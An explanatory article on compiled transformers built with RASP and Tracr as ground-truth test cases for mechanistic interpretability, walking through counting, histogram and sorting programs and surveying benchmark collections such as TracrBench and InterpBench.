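# Token counting, sorting and other toy transformer programs as tests of explanation methods

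## Why explanation methods are tested on models built from known programs

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current large language models. Researchers usually start from a trained model and work backwards to the procedure inside it. To make a compiled transformer, someone instead writes a short program, such as one that counts letters or sorts a list of numbers, and a compiler turns it into the weights of a network. Compiled transformers are useful because their makers know how they work and can check any explanation against the original program.

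Researchers who explain an ordinary trained model have no ground truth, meaning a mechanism known in advance, to check their explanation against. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody writes down the procedure that the weights end up carrying out. If a researcher concludes that three parts of such a model detect repeated names, she may be right, partly right, or wrong in a way that happens to fit her experiments. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) argue in *Tracr* that this lack of ground truth has held back the development of explanation methods. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that it also makes it hard to test the protocols used to check explanations. A protocol deserves trust only if it distinguishes true explanations from false ones in practice, and nobody has explanations known to be true for the models that researchers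 care about.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be letters, numbers or pieces of words. At each position, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues describe it as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

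An attention head moves information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over the positions it can draw on, then adds in a weighted average of what it finds there. Write x for the table of residual stream vectors, one row per position. The head's contribution is

A x W_OV, where A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ).

The matrix W_QK determines which positions each position attends to, and W_OV determines what information the head moves from those positions. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so a head computes weighted averages rather than sums. This makes counting harder for a transformer than one might expect.

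An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It computes σ(xW₁)W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. On the input "aba", a head could copy information about the first letter to the third position, where an MLP layer could then convert "there is an earlier a" into "repeated". The MLP layer could not detect the earlier letter without the head, because it has no access to other positions.

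### Circuits and interventions

The circuit for a task is the set of heads, MLP layers and connections that carry out the task. In the "aba" example, it would be the one head, the one MLP layer and the connection between them. Real models have far more candidate parts and connections. Each part adds to the residual stream and every later part reads from it, so any part can influence any later one. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) therefore maps possible connections from every part to every later part, and treats a circuit as a subset of that map.

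Researchers can test whether a part belongs to the circuit by ablating it, which means overwriting its activity with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input. A standard test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". If the model stops favouring "Mary" when a researcher zeroes a head, that head mattered for the prediction.

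An interchange intervention also takes a value from another input, but usually to test a specific prediction. For example, a researcher can run the model on a similar sentence in which Tom gives a drink to Anna, and copy one head's activity from that run into the John-and-Mary run. If that head supplies the name, the answer should move towards "Anna". Gupta and colleagues define the operation in terms of a model, a base input, a source input and a chosen part of the model. The result is the model's output on the base input with the chosen part set to the value it would have had on the source input.

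The choice of replacement value can change a test's result. Using zeros may put a model in a state it never enters in normal use, and Gupta and colleagues say that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

### Why circuits found by hand are a weak answer key

When nobody knows the true circuit of a trained model, researchers can instead test an explanation method against a circuit that people have already worked out by hand. The best known is the circuit for the John-and-Mary task, which researchers call indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this task. The explanation covers 26 attention heads in seven groups. In outline, the model finds the names in the sentence, drops the name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. "Name-mover"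 heads produce the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the wrong one (S stands for the subject, John). In a run for *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), one of the later papers that use the task as a test case, GPT-2 small got 79.7% of such prompts right.

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria, and wrote that the results supported it but also pointed to remaining gaps. One criterion, faithfulness, is whether the circuit still performs the task when researchers ablate everything else. Variengien later explained that the paper's headline score of 87% means the model keeps 87% of the gap between its score for the right name and its score for the wrong one when every part outside the circuit is set to its average.

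The 87% figure depends on how one runs the test. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a LessWrong post, identifies six ways in which ablation experiments vary and finds that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such details. The researchers could reproduce the 87% only by taking the averages over about four prompts. Larger samples gave higher scores, as did prompts with the names in one particular order. The correction, if anything, makes the circuit look better, but a score that changes with the number of prompts averaged is weak evidence that the circuit is the true one. Variengien thinks that ablating with values from other inputs does more damage than ablating with averages in this case, which would make the same circuit look worse.

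Published descriptions of individual parts can be unreliable too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent redo six published circuit analyses, then examined the disagreements. For the IOI task in another small model, Pythia-160M, earlier researchers had called one head a "previous-token head", meaning that each position looks at the one just before it. Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 examples from a large text collection, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The head may still do that job on IOI sentences, which are unusual, but the published label is not a sound standard for grading other analyses. They also found evidence that the agent's language model had memorised at least one of the tasks, and a published answer is a poor test of a system that may have been trained on it.

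The most direct evidence comes from an appendix to Gupta and colleagues' paper. They took the version of the IOI circuit that the developers of ACDC, a program for automatic circuit discovery, had used as ground truth. They then ran interchange interventions on the parts of GPT-2 small over 10,000 samples of the task. A part's effect is the share of cases in which swapping its activity changes the model's output. If the circuit were an accurate ground truth, the parts inside it would have large effects and the parts outside it almost none.

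| Effect on the output | Parts inside the circuit | Parts outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| Standard deviation | 0.041 | 0.007 |
| Lower quartile | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Median | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Upper quartile | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On average, a part inside the circuit had about three times the effect of a part outside it. But Gupta and colleagues report that some parts outside the circuit had a larger effect than some parts inside it, and the lower quartile of effects inside is 0.008, the same as the median outside. The effects are also small in both groups. Swapping the median part inside the circuit changed the output in 1.4% of cases.

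These figures leave out the MLP in layer 0 (the model's first layer), where a swap changed the output in 99.9% of cases. Wang and colleagues did not study this MLP, and the ACDC developers' answer key does not count it as part of the circuit. A method that reported it would therefore score lower, even though swapping it almost always changes the output.

Wang and colleagues may still have identified the right heads. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuit may be spread out or contain redundancies, and if one head can stand in for another, swapping either of them alone will have little effect. But the overlap makes it hard to score automatic methods against the published circuit. When a method includes a head from outside the circuit or misses one inside it, nobody can tell whether the method or the published circuit is wrong.

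### RASP, a language for transformer programs

The alternative is to start from a procedure and build the model to fit it. This requires a language for writing procedures that a transformer can carry out. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one called RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program starts with the sequences `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds the positions, counted from zero. For the input "hey", these are [h, e, y] and [0, 1, 2]. The program then builds new sequences from these with three kinds of operation.

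An MLP layer performs elementwise operations, which compute each item of the new sequence from the items at the same position. For example, `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3] on "hey".

A select operation compares two sequences and produces a selector, a table of ones and zeros that records which positions each position looks at. Take `select(indices, indices, <)`. Each row belongs to the position that looks, and each column to a position it might look at. The entry is 1 when the column's index is smaller than the row's, so every position looks at all the positions before it:

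| | h (0) | e (1) | y (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h (0) looks at | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e (1) looks at | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y (2) looks at | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An aggregate operation takes a selector and a sequence of values and, row by row, averages the values in the chosen columns. Applying the table above to the values [1, 2, 3] from `indices + 1` gives [0, 1, 1.5]. The row for "h" has no chosen columns, so the operation returns its default, 0. The row for "e" has only the first column chosen, so the operation returns 1. The row for "y" has the first two chosen, so it returns the average of 1 and 2, which is 1.5.

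Select and aggregate together perform the function of an attention head. The selector corresponds to the attention pattern A, and aggregate computes the weighted average. A trained head can spread its weights unevenly, whereas every 1 in a selector's row counts equally. To imitate a selector, a head gives the chosen pairs similar high scores and all other pairs strongly negative scores, which softmax turns into weights close to zero.

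Weiss and colleagues add one more operation, selector width, which counting and sorting programs use heavily. It counts the ones in each row of a selector. If each position in "aba" selects every position with the same letter, including itself, the widths are [2, 1, 2], the number of times each position's letter occurs. A plain average over the selected positions would lose this information, since the average of two ones equals the average of five. They therefore build selector width from the basic operations, using either one or two selectors.

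RASP also limits programmers to what the transformer architecture can do. Values can move between positions only through select and aggregate, each entry of a selector depends on a single pair of positions, and a program cannot contain a loop whose length depends on the input. People can use RASP only for tasks they know how to program, and Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in it.

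Weiss and colleagues could use a RASP program to work out how many heads and layers a transformer would need to run it, but they did not try to produce the weights. Lindner and colleagues did this with Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into a transformer's weights. Researchers can then give an explanation method the compiled network without the program and test whether it recovers the program. If the program consists of one elementwise operation and one select-aggregate pair, the network uses one MLP layer and one head. A method that reports a second head as part of the circuit is therefore wrong, and the error can't be blamed on a faulty reference answer because the network was built from the known program.

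## How a counting program and a sorting program become transformer weights

The main example in Lindner and colleagues' paper is a program called `frac_prevs`. At each position it gives the fraction of the tokens so far that are the letter "x". On the input x, a, c, x the answer is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, because the x's make up one token out of one, then one out of two, one out of three and two out of four. The program takes three lines:

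```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line is an elementwise operation that marks every x with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second builds a selector in which each position selects itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the marks over the selected positions, which gives the fraction of those tokens that are x. Attention heads compute averages, so this kind of counting suits a transformer well. Weiss and colleagues first wrote the program as a building block for checking brackets.

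### The six steps of the compiler

Tracr turns the program into weights in six steps. Like an ordinary compiler, it uses an intermediate form, Craft, which Lindner and colleagues compare to assembly code. Craft's vectors and matrices have named dimensions, so the compiler can express a rule such as "read from `is_x`, write to `frac_prevs`" before it has fixed the size of the network.

The first step produces a graph of the program with nodes `tokens`, `indices`, `is_x`, `prevs` and `frac_prevs`, and an arrow from each node to the nodes that use it. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.

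In the second step, Tracr works out which values each node can take. It can do this because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length before compiling, so the number of possible inputs is finite. In Lindner and colleagues' example, the vocabulary is "x" and "y" and an input has at most three tokens, so the indices are 0, 1 and 2, `is_x` is 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` is 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr uses simple rules for this step, and its lists sometimes include values that never occur.

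The third step translates each node separately. Here `is_x` becomes an MLP block, while `prevs` and `frac_prevs` together become one attention head. Tracr takes the blocks from a hand-designed library. If an operation works on a set of distinct values, such as letters, the MLP acts as a lookup table. If the operation works on numbers, the first half of the MLP finds which narrow range the input falls in, and the second half assigns an output to each range.

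Tracr computes the weights directly, without training, according to the code guide from DeepMind, the Google laboratory that developed the compiler. The result is slightly inexact. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024), a theoretical paper on what transformers can count, notes that Tracr compiles elementwise operations only approximately.

The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers. The network alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. The earliest place for `is_x` is the first MLP layer. The head averages `is_x`, so it must come later, and it goes into the second attention layer.

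| Layer | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Attention 1 | nothing |
| MLP 1 | `is_x` |
| Attention 2 | `prevs` and `frac_prevs` |
| MLP 2 | nothing |

Two of the four layers leave the residual stream unchanged. Tracr includes them because each block must contain one attention layer and one MLP layer. They are useful in a test because a method that includes either of them in the circuit has made a mistake.

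A slightly larger program can use one of the empty layers. Lindner and colleagues' `pair_balance` runs `frac_prevs` once for opening brackets and once for closing brackets, then subtracts the second result from the first. The compiled model has as many layers as the one for `frac_prevs`. MLP 1 and attention 2 handle both runs in parallel, and MLP 2 does the subtraction.

To find such arrangements, Tracr uses the longest chain of operations from the input to each node and a few rules of thumb. Lindner and colleagues say the resulting order is correct but sometimes not the best, so a compiled model can have more layers than its program needs.

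In the fifth step, Tracr stacks the blocks in order and reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable at every layer. In the sixth step, it produces ordinary weight matrices by merging blocks that share a layer, splitting each head's W_QK and W_OV into the smaller matrices that transformer software uses, and setting the network's depth and width to fit. The finished model is a standard transformer except that it lacks layer normalisation, a rescaling of the residual stream that most transformers apply around each layer.

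### What the fourteen dimensions hold

Lindner and colleagues trace `frac_prevs` through a model that accepts up to five tokens, drawn from the letters a, b, c and x. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, each with a name and a fixed meaning.

| Dimensions | Number | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens`: a, b, c, x | 4 | the letter at this position |
| `tokens`: start, filler | 2 | marks for two special tokens |
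| `indices`: 0 to 4 | 5 | the position's index |
| `one` | 1 | always 1 |
| `is_x` | 1 | 1 if the letter is x, otherwise 0 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | the answer |

The first twelve dimensions hold the input embedding, which is the vector the model starts from at each position. The other two are empty until MLP 1 fills `is_x` and attention 2 fills `frac_prevs`. The start (beginning-of-sequence) token comes before every input and has no index of its own. The filler token pads short inputs.

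The table contains two kinds of encoding. A categorical encoding has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the variable's value and zeros in the rest. Tracr stores tokens and indices this way. At the second position of x, a, c, x, the dimensions for "a" and for index 1 contain a 1, and the other letter and index dimensions contain 0. A numerical encoding has one dimension, whose entry is the value itself, so the entry for `frac_prevs` at the same position ends up as 1/2. Variables are categorical unless the programmer marks them as numerical.

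A program usually needs both numerical and categorical variables, because some operations work with only one kind. Averaging requires numerical variables. The average of 1 and 0 is 1/2, but the average of a categorical "a" and a categorical "c" would be half of each letter, which corresponds to no letter in the vocabulary. Selectors accept only categorical inputs.

Categorical variables take up more dimensions. For this program, a vocabulary of V letters and a maximum of N tokens give a residual stream of V + N + 5 dimensions, so the network grows with the vocabulary even though the program stays the same length. Lindner and colleagues compressed the model and found that many of these dimensions were unnecessary.

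### How a compiled head attends

The selector `prevs` must assign a score of 1 to each pair of positions in which the second comes no later than the first, and 0 to every other pair. A categorical encoding represents each position's index as a vector of zeros with a single 1. Multiplying W_QK by one position's vector picks out a row of the matrix, and multiplying by the other's picks out a column. The score is the entry where the two meet, so Tracr can write the selector into the matrix as a table of ones and zeros.

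With numerical encodings, the score for indices i and j would be a fixed multiple of i × j, and no such multiple equals 1 whenever j is at most i and 0 otherwise.

Tracr multiplies all scores by 100 so that unselected positions receive almost no weight. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, so scores of 1 and 0 would give a selected position only about 2.7 times the weight of an unselected one. Without the scaling, at the first position of x, a, c, x, where the answer should be 1, the head would mix in the three later tokens and return 0.65 (ignoring the start token). With it, a selected position outweighs an unselected one by a factor of about 10⁴³. If the selector picks k positions, each receives a weight very close to 1/k.

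A selector row can also contain no ones, like the row for "h" in the earlier "hey" example, where the result should be the default, 0. Softmax cannot express such a row. A head with equal scores for all three positions would return 2, the average of the values 1, 2 and 3. DeepMind's guide explains that softmax naturally treats a row of zeros like a row of ones.

The start token solves this problem by serving as a default target. Tracr adds 1/2 to its score before multiplying by 100:

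W_QK = 100 (S + β B), with β = 1/2.

S is the selector's table. B connects the query position's `one` dimension to the start token's own dimension. Because `one` is 1 everywhere, the start token gets the same bonus for every query position. After scaling, selected positions score 100, the start token 50 and unselected positions 0. If the selector selects any position, the start token gets only about 2 × 10⁻²² of a selected position's weight. If it selects none, the start token gets practically all the weight, and because it has no value to pass on, the result is 0. Lindner and colleagues chose this solution for practical reasons, but they note that trained models sometimes show similar behaviour.

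The head's other matrix, W_OV, only has to read `is_x` and write the average to `frac_prevs`. The full run on x, a, c, x looks like this:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `is_x` after MLP 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Weight on each | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| `frac_prevs` after attention 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

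In the last column, the head gives each of the four tokens a weight of 1/4. Two of them are x's, so the result is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The output step then reads the answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

The selector has to exclude later positions because the heads in this model can attend in both directions. Most language models use causal attention, in which a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Tracr can also compile programs for causal attention, and `frac_prevs` then doesn't need to exclude later tokens itself. In Tracr's program library, DeepMind (2022) lists `frac_prevs` among the programs that work with either kind of attention. It lists the histogram and sorting programs among those that need the whole input, so they fail under causal attention.

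### Counting with selector width

`frac_prevs` gives the fraction of tokens so far that are x. On the sequence x, a, c, x, this is 1/2 after both the second and fourth tokens, although the number of x's rises from one to two. To get the count, a program has to undo the division built into attention.

Yang and Chiang work around the division by storing a count at the i-th token divided by i + 1, where the extra 1 comes from the start token. On x, a, c, x, the counts of x are 1, 1, 1 and 2, which become 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. Programs can still compare two counts at the same position, since dividing both by the same number doesn't change which is larger. Programs that check brackets need little more than this. Yang and Chiang's construction also works for inputs of any length, whereas Tracr needs a maximum length.

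Tracr uses the start token to recover the actual count. To compute the width of a selector, it sets β to 1 instead of 1/2, so the start token scores 100, the same as a selected position. If the selector picks w positions, the head divides its attention equally among w + 1 positions, including the start token.

The head copies only the start token's mark, which is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. Its output is therefore the weight on the start token:

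s = 1/(1 + w).

The next MLP layer solves this for w:

w = 1/s − 1.

If the selector picks nothing, the start token gets all the attention, so s is 1 and w is 0. If it picks three positions, s is 1/4 and w is 3. The MLP layer also clears the result at the start token's position, which is not part of the input.

An MLP layer has no built-in way to divide, but here it needs to handle only a few known inputs. With at most five tokens, s can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 or 1/6, and the layer maps each value to the right count. As the maximum length grows, the layer has to distinguish values that are closer together. Counts of 4 and 5 correspond to values 1/30 apart, while those for 99 and 100 are 1/10,100 apart.

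Weiss and colleagues use the same principle to find the length of an input. They put a 1 at the first position and zeros elsewhere, then average over all n positions. The average is 1/n, and its reciprocal is the length. Lindner and colleagues built selector width into the compiler rather than composing it from RASP's basic operations, because the most efficient version needs the start token, which a RASP program cannot access.

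Tracr programs compute the length of an input as the width of a selector that picks every position. Many other programs use this length. To reverse a list, for example, each position attends to the position with index `length - indices - 1`. DeepMind's guide compiles this program for the numbers 1 to 3, and the resulting transformer turns 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1.

The histogram program counts how often each token occurs. It needs one selector and its width:

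```
same_tok = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same_tok)
```

On "abac", each "a" selects both a's, while "b" and "c" select only themselves.

| | a | b | a | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions selected | 0 and 2 | 1 | 0 and 2 | 3 |
| Weight on the start token | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| `hist` after the MLP layer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Computing selector width takes an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, the same order as in a transformer block. The histogram program therefore fits in a single block and uses both layers.

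### Sorting by counting

Many sorting programs loop through a list, comparing and swapping items, which RASP does not allow. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), a collection of 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers, describes a program that instead counts, for each item, how many other items are smaller, and uses the count as the item's new position. Thurnherr and Scheurer point out that comparing every item with every other would be inefficient in a conventional language but suits a transformer.

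The sorting program, which Lindner and colleagues call `sort_unique`, places each item by counting how many items are smaller. For the input 3, 1, 2, two items are smaller than 3, so 3 goes to position 2, the last of the three. No item is smaller than 1, so 1 goes to position 0. One item is smaller than 2, so 2 goes to position 1.

| Line of the program | Result on 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|
| `smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)` | 3 selects 1 and 2; 1 selects nothing; 2 selects 1 |
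| `target_pos = selector_width(smaller)` | 2, 0, 1 |
| `sel_sort = select(target_pos, indices, ==)` | position 0 selects the 1; position 1 selects the 2; position 2 selects the 3 |
| `sort = aggregate(sel_sort, tokens)` | 1, 2, 3 |

In the compiled model, attention 1 and MLP 1 compute the selector width. The head's attention weights on the start token are 1/3, 1 and 1/2, which MLP 1 converts into 2, 0 and 1. Attention 2 then moves the tokens. A head can only bring information to the query position, so each position reads the token whose target matches its own index. MLP 2 does nothing. The program uses two heads and one MLP layer, one head more than `frac_prevs`.

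It also needs a wider residual stream. Lindner and colleagues show the model sorting 3, 5, 4, 2, with a vocabulary of the numbers 1 to 5 and at most five tokens. The names they print for its dimensions add up to 25:

| Dimensions | Number |
|---|---|
| `tokens`: 1 to 5, start, filler | 7 |
| `indices`: 0 to 4 | 5 |
| `one` | 1 |
| Weight on the start token | 1 |
| `target_pos`: 0 to 5 | 6 |
| `sort`: 1 to 5 | 5 |

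The encoding of each variable depends on what the program does with it. The weight on the start token is numerical because it is a fraction. The target position has to be categorical because the second selector compares it with the index. The sorted result can also be categorical, because each position fetches a single token and the head never has to blend two. No token ever has 5 as its target position, since at most four of five different numbers can be smaller than a given one. The second step lists that value anyway, so its dimension is always zero.

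The comparison in the first line must be a strict "smaller than". The program printed in Lindner and colleagues' paper has "smaller than or equal to", which would make every item count itself. For the input 3, 1, 2, the target positions would then be 3, 1 and 2. Position 0 would receive no token, positions 1 and 2 would receive the 1 and the 2, and the 3 would be lost because position 3 is beyond the end of the input. The printed sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper's text describes the count as the number of smaller elements, and both DeepMind's program library and the listing in *TracrBench* use the strict comparison.

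### Sorting with duplicates

The program works only if all items are different. Suppose the input is 2, 4, 1, 2. Only the 1 is smaller than 2, so both 2s have target position 1. The head at position 1 selects both and averages them, which still gives 2. But no item has target position 2, so the head at that position attends to the start token instead and returns nothing. The output is 1, 2, an empty position and 4.

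Weiss and colleagues break ties inside the selector. In their version, one item also counts as smaller than another if the two are equal and it comes earlier in the input. This requires combining several selectors, which Tracr does not support because a head has no efficient way to do it in general. Lindner and colleagues instead add a small multiple of each item's index before the comparison, so that no two items are equal any more. With a maximum length of five, the program can add one fifth of the index:

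| Item | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sorting key | 2.0 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Number of smaller keys | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Every item now has its own target position. The keys only determine where the items go, and the head in the last step moves the original items, so the output is 1, 2, 2, 4. Equal items keep their input order.

The amount added must stay below the smallest gap between different items, or it can change their order. Here the largest index is 4 and adds 0.8, which is safe for whole numbers. DeepMind's library multiplies the index by `min_key`, documented as the smallest value a key can have, and divides by the maximum length. This works when the keys are whole numbers and the smallest is 1, but it can fail otherwise. If `min_key` is 3, a 3 at index 4 gets the key 5.4 and is sorted after a 4 at index 0, whose key stays 4.

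The formula for the keys in the appendix of Lindner and colleagues' paper also appears to be wrong. It adds the index and `min_key` to the item, then divides the sum by the maximum length. For the input 2, 4, 1, 2, this gives keys of 0.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2, which put the first 2 before the 1 and tie the 4 with the second 2. The library's version matches the paper's description and sorts this input correctly.

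The repair makes the model larger. MLP 1 now computes the new keys, attention 1 is unused, and the layers of `sort_unique` come after both. The keys also take up many dimensions, because a selector needs categorical inputs and each key therefore gets its own dimension. Five possible numbers at five positions give 25 keys.

Ties are a bigger problem when a program sorts items by something other than their own value. DeepMind's library has a program that puts the most frequent tokens first. It computes the histogram, multiplies the counts by −1 and uses the results as sorting keys. On 2, 4, 2, 1 the keys are −2, −1, −2 and −1. Without the repair, the 4 and the 1 would share target position 2, which would receive an even mixture of the two tokens. The repair adds a fifth of the index to each key, which changes the keys to −2, −0.8, −1.6 and −0.4, and the output is 2, 2, 4, 1.

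## Which tasks are used and how large their programs are

Researchers take most of their test tasks from three collections. Weiss and colleagues wrote the first in 2021 to demonstrate RASP. Thurnherr and Scheurer released TracrBench, which has 121 programs, in 2024. Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench the same year. It has 85 models based on RASP programs, and 59 of those programs come from TracrBench. Most of the programs in these collections are very small, and many never move information between positions, even though the task lists look varied.

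### The original RASP tasks

Weiss and colleagues' tasks include reversing a sequence, counting how often each token occurs, sorting, putting the most frequent tokens first and checking brackets.

Weiss and colleagues also wrote a "double histogram", which gives, for each token, the number of different tokens that occur as often as it does, including itself. On "aaabbccdef" the answer is 1 at each "a", because no other letter occurs three times. It is 2 at each "b" and "c", which both occur twice, and 3 at "d", "e" and "f", which each occur once. The program first computes an ordinary histogram. Each position then selects the first occurrence of every token with the same count, so that the two b's count as one letter. The number of positions selected is the answer. They calculated that a transformer needs two layers and three heads for this program.

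One of the bracket programs handles two kinds of brackets and ignores how the two kinds overlap, so it accepts "([)]". For each kind it runs `pair_balance`, described earlier, which gives these running balances:

| | ( | [ | ) | ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of round brackets | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Balance of square brackets | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

The program accepts the input if both balances end at 0 and neither was ever negative. The second condition rules out inputs like ")(", where the balance ends at 0 but is −1 after the first token. The program also takes two layers and three heads. Weiss and colleagues also showed that, for any number of bracket kinds, transformers can check the stricter version, in which brackets of different kinds must nest properly.

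Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the set, though they had to change a few. The double histogram program would need changing because its last selector combines two conditions.

### What the newer collections ask for

Thurnherr and Scheurer collected tasks for TracrBench by asking language models for simple algorithms, choosing the suitable ones by hand and adding some from an earlier paper. One of the easiest is index parity, which replaces each item with 0 if its index is even and 1 if the index is odd. The input 5, 5, 5, 5 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. The output depends only on the index, so a single MLP layer can look it up.

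Another task is to multiply each item by the length of the input, so that 2, 4, 6 becomes 6, 12, 18. This requires attention because a position's own token and index do not determine the input's length.

Checking for a palindrome takes more steps. A program can reverse the sequence, compare each item with its counterpart and then check whether every pair matched. The program needs attention to find the length, fetch the counterparts and gather the results. Another task is to evaluate a polynomial. The first number is x and the others are the coefficients, so for 3, 4, 2, 1 the model has to output 4 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 1 = 43 at every position.

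About half of the tasks that Thurnherr and Scheurer list use no information from other positions. They include adding 1 to each number, squaring it, taking its sine and checking whether it is prime. Some are harder to program than others, but the compiled models hardly differ. For the prime check, the RASP program applies a Python function with a loop to each token. The compiled model looks up the answer, just as the squaring model looks up a square, and does no division.

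The prime check also shows why the ground truth has to be the program rather than its name. The function printed in Thurnherr and Scheurer's paper tries divisors from 2 up to, but not including, half the number. For 4, that range is empty, so the function returns "prime". A model compiled from this code would make the same mistake, and the explanation "this layer detects prime numbers" would be wrong about 4.

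For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues used 26 programs they had generated with GPT-4 and the 59 from TracrBench. They then trained new transformers to carry out the programs, as the next section explains. One task, removing consecutive duplicates, appears in both task lists, so the 85 models cover 84 different tasks. An 86th model performs a simplified version of the John-and-Mary task.

Several InterpBench tasks sound like language processing but can be solved by looking up each word separately, because each word is a single token. One model detects spam, another classifies words as positive, negative or neutral by their emojis, and a third computes the ratio of vowels to consonants in each word. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled the parts of the InterpBench models for *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* In their example from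 the spam detector, an MLP layer checks each word against a list of keywords, regardless of the words around it, and the model labels "Hi" as not spam and "offer" and "free" as spam.

Khan and colleagues mention sorting among InterpBench's tasks, but neither of the two lists from Gupta and colleagues includes a program that sorts. The closest program reverses a sequence if it is in ascending order. A method's score on InterpBench is therefore not direct evidence that the method can explain a model that sorts.

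### Three measures of size

The size of a test case can mean the number of RASP operations in its program, working parts in its circuit or parameters in its model, and a test case that is large by one measure can be tiny by another.

Thurnherr and Scheurer measure a program's size by its number of RASP function calls, counting `tokens` and `indices` as calls. They prefer this to counting lines of code because many lines may be ordinary Python. The prime check, for example, takes several lines but only two RASP calls. Most TracrBench programs have between 3 and 10 calls, with a peak at around 6, and the largest has 43.

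The number of calls is only a rough guide to the size of the circuit. In the table below, each written use of `tokens` or `indices` counts as one call.

| Program | RASP calls | Attention heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime check | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Histogram | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting with duplicates | 9 | 2 | 2 |

`frac_prevs` has two more calls than the histogram program but needs the same number of parts, because `tokens` and `indices` count as calls but don't need a part. Tracr also merges consecutive elementwise operations into one. A typical TracrBench program of about six calls may therefore need only two or three parts.

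The number of parameters depends heavily on the vocabulary size and the maximum input length. With 100 letters and ten positions, the `frac_prevs` model would have 115 residual stream dimensions instead of 14. The matrix W_QK has one entry for every pair of dimensions, so it would grow from 196 entries to 13,225. The circuit would still have one head and one MLP layer.

TracrBench's largest model has 2.7 million parameters, although its program is short and no input in the collection has more than ten items. Most weights in a compiled model are zero.

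The number of parts outside the circuit also matters, because an explanation method has to rule them out. Compiled models usually have one or two heads per layer, but Gupta and colleagues gave theirs up to four so that some heads would not belong to the circuit. Their `frac_prevs` model has two layers. With four heads in each, it would have ten parts (eight heads and two MLP layers), and a method would have to identify the two that belong to the circuit.

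### How many parts the circuits have

Khan and colleagues' benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, gives a full count of the working parts in InterpBench's 84 RASP-based circuits. There are 163, or 1.94 per circuit on average. The smallest circuits have one part and the largest has ten. Of the 163 parts, 120 are MLP layers and 43 are attention heads. Khan and colleagues sorted them by what they do:

| Role | Type of part | Number | What it does |
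|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP layer | 72 | turns one value into another at the same position |
| Combiner | MLP layer | 33 | merges two or more values at the same position |
| Indicator | MLP layer | 15 | marks whether a token has some property |
| Aggregator | attention head | 32 | summarises several positions, for example as a count or a fraction |
| Router | attention head | 11 | copies a token from one position to another |

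In the `frac_prevs` model, the MLP layer that marks each "x" is an indicator, and the head that averages the marks is an aggregator.

The 84 circuits have 43 attention heads in total, so at least 41 circuits have none and move no information between positions. The real number is probably higher, because some circuits have more than one head. Based on the task descriptions, around 55 of the 84 tasks need only the token and index at each position.

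This limits what the benchmark can test. In a circuit without heads, a method only has to find the right MLP layers. A method that does this perfectly may still be unable to trace how information moves between words, which is a large part of explaining a language model. Copying a token to a new position is even rarer. There are 11 routers in total, so at most 11 circuits include this step, although reversing and sorting both depend on it.

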